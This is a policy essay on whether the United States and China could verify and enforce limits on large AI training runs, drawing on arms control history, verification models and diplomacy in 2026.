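Suppose a dangerous model requires 10^26 FLOP and a violator has 100,000 H100s. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, the run would pass their limit of 10^24 FLOP after three hours and reach 10^26 after about 12 days. Five days for clarification and one for access would leave less than six days to detect the run, reach a decision and stop it. If the violator had only 10,000 chips, the run would take almost four months to reach 10^26.

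The run would not break a limit of 10^26 until the dangerous model was finished. A lower limit would give earlier warning, as would a duty to declare large runs before they begin. Better algorithms would shorten the warning. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, after two years 100,000 chips could train the same model in about eight hours. This is one reason the draft treaty also restricts research.

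An alarm raised after training has ended comes too late to stop the model from being built. The developer can copy the model in minutes and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Even if inspectors seized the whole cluster, they could not be sure they had found every copy. The parties would then have to monitor inference wherever a copy might be running, which is much more intrusive than stopping a training run.

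More frequent checks would help, but Baker and colleagues estimate that checking declarations ten times as often would cost about ten times as much. They add that saving a few hours matters little if governments then deliberate for days. Governments might do better to agree beforehand that operators must switch off a suspect cluster within hours of an unexplained alarm.

States could also slow a breakout. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled their AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They propose keeping the chips, because existing AI is useful, but letting the council cap yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling.

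### Possible responses and the missing enforcer

Most of the available responses could punish a violator, but few could interrupt a training run:

| Response | Who could decide on it | Could it stop a run in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Order to pause the run | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Yes, if the host obeys |
| More monitoring or surrender of chips | The council, by consensus | Only if the host cooperates |
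| Sanctions and export controls | Any government | Probably not |
| Breaking the same limit in return | The other party | No |
| Remote shutdown | The council, or either government if both install kill switches | Yes, on chips that have the feature |
| Sabotage, seizure or military strikes | Any party with "credible evidence" | Possibly, but at the risk of war |

The draft treaty calls the last group "Protective Actions" and allows them only when other measures have failed or there is no time to try them. The parties would promise not to retaliate against actions that met the treaty's conditions.

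Nuclear powers seem unlikely to keep this promise. The United States and China could put heavy pressure on a small country, but neither could bomb the other's data centers without risking a catastrophic war, and no higher authority could force either to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after it left the NPT, and North Korea is far weaker than either country. Their rules for withdrawal have the same problem. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger chip clusters, but a great power could refuse to do so.

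Arms control between Washington and Moscow had no enforcer either. If one side cheated, the other could stop complying too, and Baker and colleagues list this among the possible responses to a violation of an AI agreement. It could deter cheating if the agreement were mainly meant to keep either country from gaining an advantage, and if the other party could restart its own training quickly. It would be a poor remedy if the two governments had agreed to the limit because they considered any model that exceeded it dangerous, since the response would produce a second such model.

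Remote shutdown could partly make up for the lack of an enforcer. Scher and colleagues describe kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's declared clusters. Alternatively, new chips could require regular approval from several governments and stop working if one refused. Both methods could work within the breakout time, but not on undeclared older chips that lack these controls. Both would also let a rival, or a hacker who obtained the keys, shut down services that hospitals and banks rely on. To prevent abuse, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, but if the accused government were one of them, it could again veto action against itself.

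## Would the United States and China let inspectors in?

Neither government has publicly offered to let the other inspect its AI data centers. The simplest explanation is that neither wants a limit badly enough. But research on arms control suggests they could fail to agree even if both wanted one, because access that proves compliance can also expose secrets.

### Why willing states can fail to agree

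Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a bargain between two states. One could arm in secret, and the other offers concessions if it doesn't. Letting inspectors in makes cheating easier to catch, but the inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race, such as where a base is weakest. If they learn too much, their government may prefer to exploit the knowledge and abandon the deal. An agreement with inspections is therefore possible only if

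access needed to deter cheating ≤ access the inspected state can safely allow

The access needed depends partly on how fast a cheater could succeed. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, the model's condition for deterring secret cheating is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices a program that hasn't succeeded yet. S is what the deal saves the two states together, G is how much better off the cheater is after succeeding than after punishment, and k is the cost of the attempt. Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret program has a 10% chance of success per period, the other side has to notice it at least 33% of the time. If the chance of success rises to 15%, the other side has to notice it at least 59% of the time. A training run can finish in weeks, so an AI agreement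 would need to give inspectors a lot of access.

Coe and Vaynman show that, in their model, two states could always find a deal if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. That result assumes that enough access makes detection certain and that inspections never wrongly flag a compliant state. Neither assumption currently holds for AI, so the model probably overstates the prospects for a deal on AI, even before accounting for the secrets that inspections could expose.

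The historical cases fit the argument fairly well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted inspections to ensure that Germany stayed weaker. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections. In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself, and the superpowers accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they thought the risk to their security was low. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors partly because it feared, correctly, that Washington would use them against Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, so the cases are better evidence that the trade-off matters than of how often it decides the outcome.

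The trade-off is worse when inspected sites hold other secrets and when the state is generally closed. By this standard, it is worse for China than for the United States, where private companies own most of the relevant sites and the press reports on them.

### Where AI data centers fall

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. They rate each one on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and on how widely armies and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access. If the technology is everywhere, that access reveals more about other things. The researchers coded 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period, which gave 29 cases:

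| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits, later with inspections | Warships: limits that states verified from outside |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right a "dead zone". Only one of its five cases produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to settle such questions could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing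 information.

AI data centers seem to belong in the dead zone too, because permitted and forbidden training use the same chips, which also serve banks, hospitals, laboratories and armed forces. But Vaynman and Volpe excluded means of production and components such as microprocessors from their study, so applying their scales to data centers goes beyond their evidence. They also rated technologies "high" or "low" by judgment, though they publish their criteria.

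The need for inspections can change as a technology develops. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so the United States stopped demanding inspections.

Governments could deliberately create a similar separation for AI by confining large training runs to a few registered sites, keeping military work out of those sites, and limiting the bandwidth between chips everywhere else. This would make violations easier to recognize and leave fewer unrelated secrets for inspectors to find. But the military work would still have to run somewhere, and that location would be a good place to hide a training run.

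### How much verification is enough?

The access inspectors need depends partly on what is limited, but governments still have to decide how much doubt they will accept. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, Moscow offered to let inspectors visit the sites of three suspicious tremors a year, and Washington asked for seven. They differed partly over how much doubt was acceptable, but also over procedures and wording.

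Suppose there were 100 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. Each secret test would have had a 3% chance of a visit under the Soviet offer of three visits a year, and a 7% chance under the American offer of seven. If a country carried out five secret tests, the chance that inspectors visited at least one would have been about 14% (1 − 0.97^5) under the Soviet offer and 30% (1 − 0.93^5) under the American one. Seven visits are better than three, but there was no seismological reason to consider 30% adequate and 14% inadequate.

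Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how politicians used this kind of uncertainty. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how useful this was depended on the geology, the construction work and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed that everything would go well for the cheater, while supporters stressed how difficult cheating would be. Scientific evidence narrowed the range of reasonable answers but still left more than one.

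The same dispute could easily arise over the power meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated. A supporter of an agreement could argue that few governments would risk an 87% chance of detection within a day. An opponent could point to the disguised runs that would probably never have set off the alarm and demand a meter on every rack.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that in AI these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians and security agencies who dislike the agreement then use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of spying. Better AI speeds up this cycle, because a rival could combine harmless-looking records with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific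 papers to work out a laboratory's schedule. It could also store the records and analyze them years later with stronger systems.

One option is to limit inspectors to checking narrow claims, using cryptographic proofs that keep the underlying data private. Lawfare suggests this for a treaty between the United States and China. Encouragingly, a Chinese expert, Dong, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University, that cryptography can already provide such proofs. But they are still far too slow to cover a frontier training run, so inspectors would have to rely on trusted hardware in the meantime.

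Daley also wants "filterability", meaning that a system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected state verify what was kept. This could greatly reduce the information disclosed. A meter that takes two readings a second produces 172,800 a day, while a filtered report could be a single yes or no each week. Yet a single "no" might reveal that a secret military project had started. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that this would work for a whole verification regime against a hostile state.

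Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that some of the information is not so sensitive, because leading companies in both countries probably already know most industry-level technical facts, such as how computing power relates to a model's abilities. Publishing those facts would therefore hardly change the balance between the countries. This seems reasonable for general trends, but inspectors would need facts about particular sites and training runs.

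Jointly tested equipment is the reply with the best historical support. American and Soviet experts settled their dispute over the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk in five days, and the Open Skies parties certified each other's cameras. Washington and Moscow also didn't keep demanding more access. New START replaced permanent monitoring at missile factories with satellites and advance notice. Daley's loop therefore isn't inevitable, but it is more likely with data centers than it was with missiles, because satellites can't replace much of the inspection inside a data center.

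### What Washington would gain and lose

Daley's argument assumes that both governments want early warning of each other's progress. A country that expects its lead to become permanent has less reason to want this, since monitoring would give its rival time to respond.

American officials talk as if they want to protect a lead. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips and that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under license, according to Reuters. He called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump also worried about giving up America's edge. In September, he said that working with Xi Jinping on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says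 working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

These objections are mainly to limits, not to inspection. An equal compute threshold would first constrain the country with more chips. Requiring both countries to declare large training runs in advance would burden the United States much less but also give less protection.

Distrust of Chinese companies is a further obstacle. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026), three American security agencies in September accused six of them of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026). The greater danger from inspections is that an inspector could help someone steal the model itself. Inspections wouldn't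 make distillation much easier, because it only requires access to a model's answers.

Opinion in the AI industry is divided. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that many in the industry are uneasy even about a voluntary review by their own government. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give officials up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before release, and some see this as the first step toward licensing. They would find Chinese inspectors much harder to accept.

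David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan for American AI legislation "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies use regulation to hold back competitors. The plan didn't involve foreign inspectors, but critics could say the same of a treaty if only the largest companies could afford to comply. Negotiators could reduce this problem by exempting small clusters, but that would leave more places to hide violations.

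Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, objects that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order and so don't share America's interest in stability. If true, this is a good reason not to rely on promises, but a weaker argument against verified limits, because the United States and the Soviet Union also had opposing aims when they signed the INF Treaty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, good enough monitoring makes the other side's intentions matter less.

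### What Beijing would gain and lose

China is behind in chips, so it has more reason than the United States to welcome warning or a limit. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and he repeated the point in Shenzhen in November. The two countries are beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety, according to an essay from CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University. China's official AI safety framework also lists the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk, the Asia Society notes, but none of this commits Beijing to inspections.

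China's record on inspection is mixed. As one of the five recognized nuclear powers, it doesn't have to accept IAEA safeguards, but it has voluntarily opened some civilian sites and has had an Additional Protocol in force since 2002. IAEA inspectors work there alongside two Chinese agencies. *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests this arrangement as a precedent for AI, even though both agencies belong to ministries that the Communist Party leads.

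China has been more resistant when other governments could decide where inspectors go. Near the end of the test ban negotiations in 1996, it insisted that an on-site inspection require 30 of 51 votes on the treaty's council rather than a simple majority. In 2021, it rejected a World Health Organization plan that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. It has never accepted American inspections of its nuclear forces. An international inspectorate at civilian data centers therefore looks more acceptable to Beijing than the teams of American inspectors in MIRI's draft treaty. A broad right to demand challenge inspections looks like the hardest part to negotiate.

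Export controls give China a reason to refuse inspections. A full chip inventory would show Washington how many smuggled chips had reached China, which companies held them and how well Chinese replacements were doing. American officials could use the list to tighten the controls. Washington could promise not to, or offer to relax some controls in return, but three days before the Shenzhen meeting it announced further restrictions.

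Even talks can look like intelligence gathering. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the dialogue for its insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That rationale may persuade skeptics in Washington, but it could also make officials in Beijing suspicious of the talks.

### Diplomacy in 2026

The two governments held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the US administration changed. The Asia Society attributes this largely to the dialogue's reliance on diplomats who lacked technical expertise and had no authority over frontier models.

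In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports that before meeting Xi in Washington that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. The summit still produced the channel for AI-related incidents. The Chinese summary in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) mentions this channel and a dialogue to "exchange views" on risks and benefits, but not verification.

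After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said they had agreed that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the same gathering, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. By late November, neither side had explained how the leaders' understanding on military AI would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

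The incident channel could be useful in a crisis, but a state can report an incident without giving anyone access to a data center, so the channel is little evidence that either government would accept inspectors. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it. Trump's statements suggest that Washington is not yet open to one.

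The Asia Society thinks that even with more political will, neither government has an institution ready to run such an agreement. The American body with the most expertise in testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can't regulate companies, and the White House removed its new director after four days in April 2026. In China, several ministries and security agencies share responsibility, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models. The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and lead to technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures instead of a single arms control treaty. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) also favors a modest approach, "AI safety in parallel".

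Researchers have gone further than their governments. On November 24, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih and colleagues published their joint paper through the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit. They treat oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary, and discuss how the countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. The paper is good evidence that experts from both countries can agree on what to study, but it doesn't commit either government. Shih and colleagues say that finding acceptable arrangements will require more testing and the involvement of officials and industry.

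### Testing the tools before a treaty

Joint technical work could start while the governments still disagree about limits. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues consider verification research one of the more suitable areas for such work (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). IFP recommends using the existing US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures.

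Nuclear testing offers precedents for both technical cooperation and political disagreement. In 1976, government-appointed seismologists from many countries formed the Group of Scientific Experts in Geneva. Over two decades, they designed a worldwide system for detecting explosions and tested it in several large trials. This work solved much of the detection problem, and negotiators could build on it when they wrote the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. But the politics remained unsettled, and the treaty has never entered into force. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

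A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but by 1988 the US Senate had still not approved it, and Washington suspected that some Soviet tests were over the limit. In the Joint Verification Experiment that year, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan a month later. The Americans buried a cable near the bomb and estimated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed and shortened the cable. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

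This experiment shows that rivals can test intrusive equipment at some of their most secret sites. But it took place 14 years after the two sides had agreed on the limit, when relations were improving quickly, and an AI experiment in 2027 would have neither advantage.

A joint experiment could still be cheap and fairly safe. Each country could train a publicly available model on a small cluster and try to disguise the work, while the other tried to detect it with a power meter or network tap that both had examined. Daley recommends agreeing beforehand on what kinds of cheating to test, having independent teams repeat the work and publishing the range of uncertainty. The results would make it harder for opponents to invent technical objections later, and for supporters to exaggerate what the tools can do. Daley also wants short development cycles, since a detector that took 20 years to develop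 would be useless against new chips and training methods. But each government would have a reason to keep its best disguises secret, so detection rates would probably be higher in the experiment than against a real violator.
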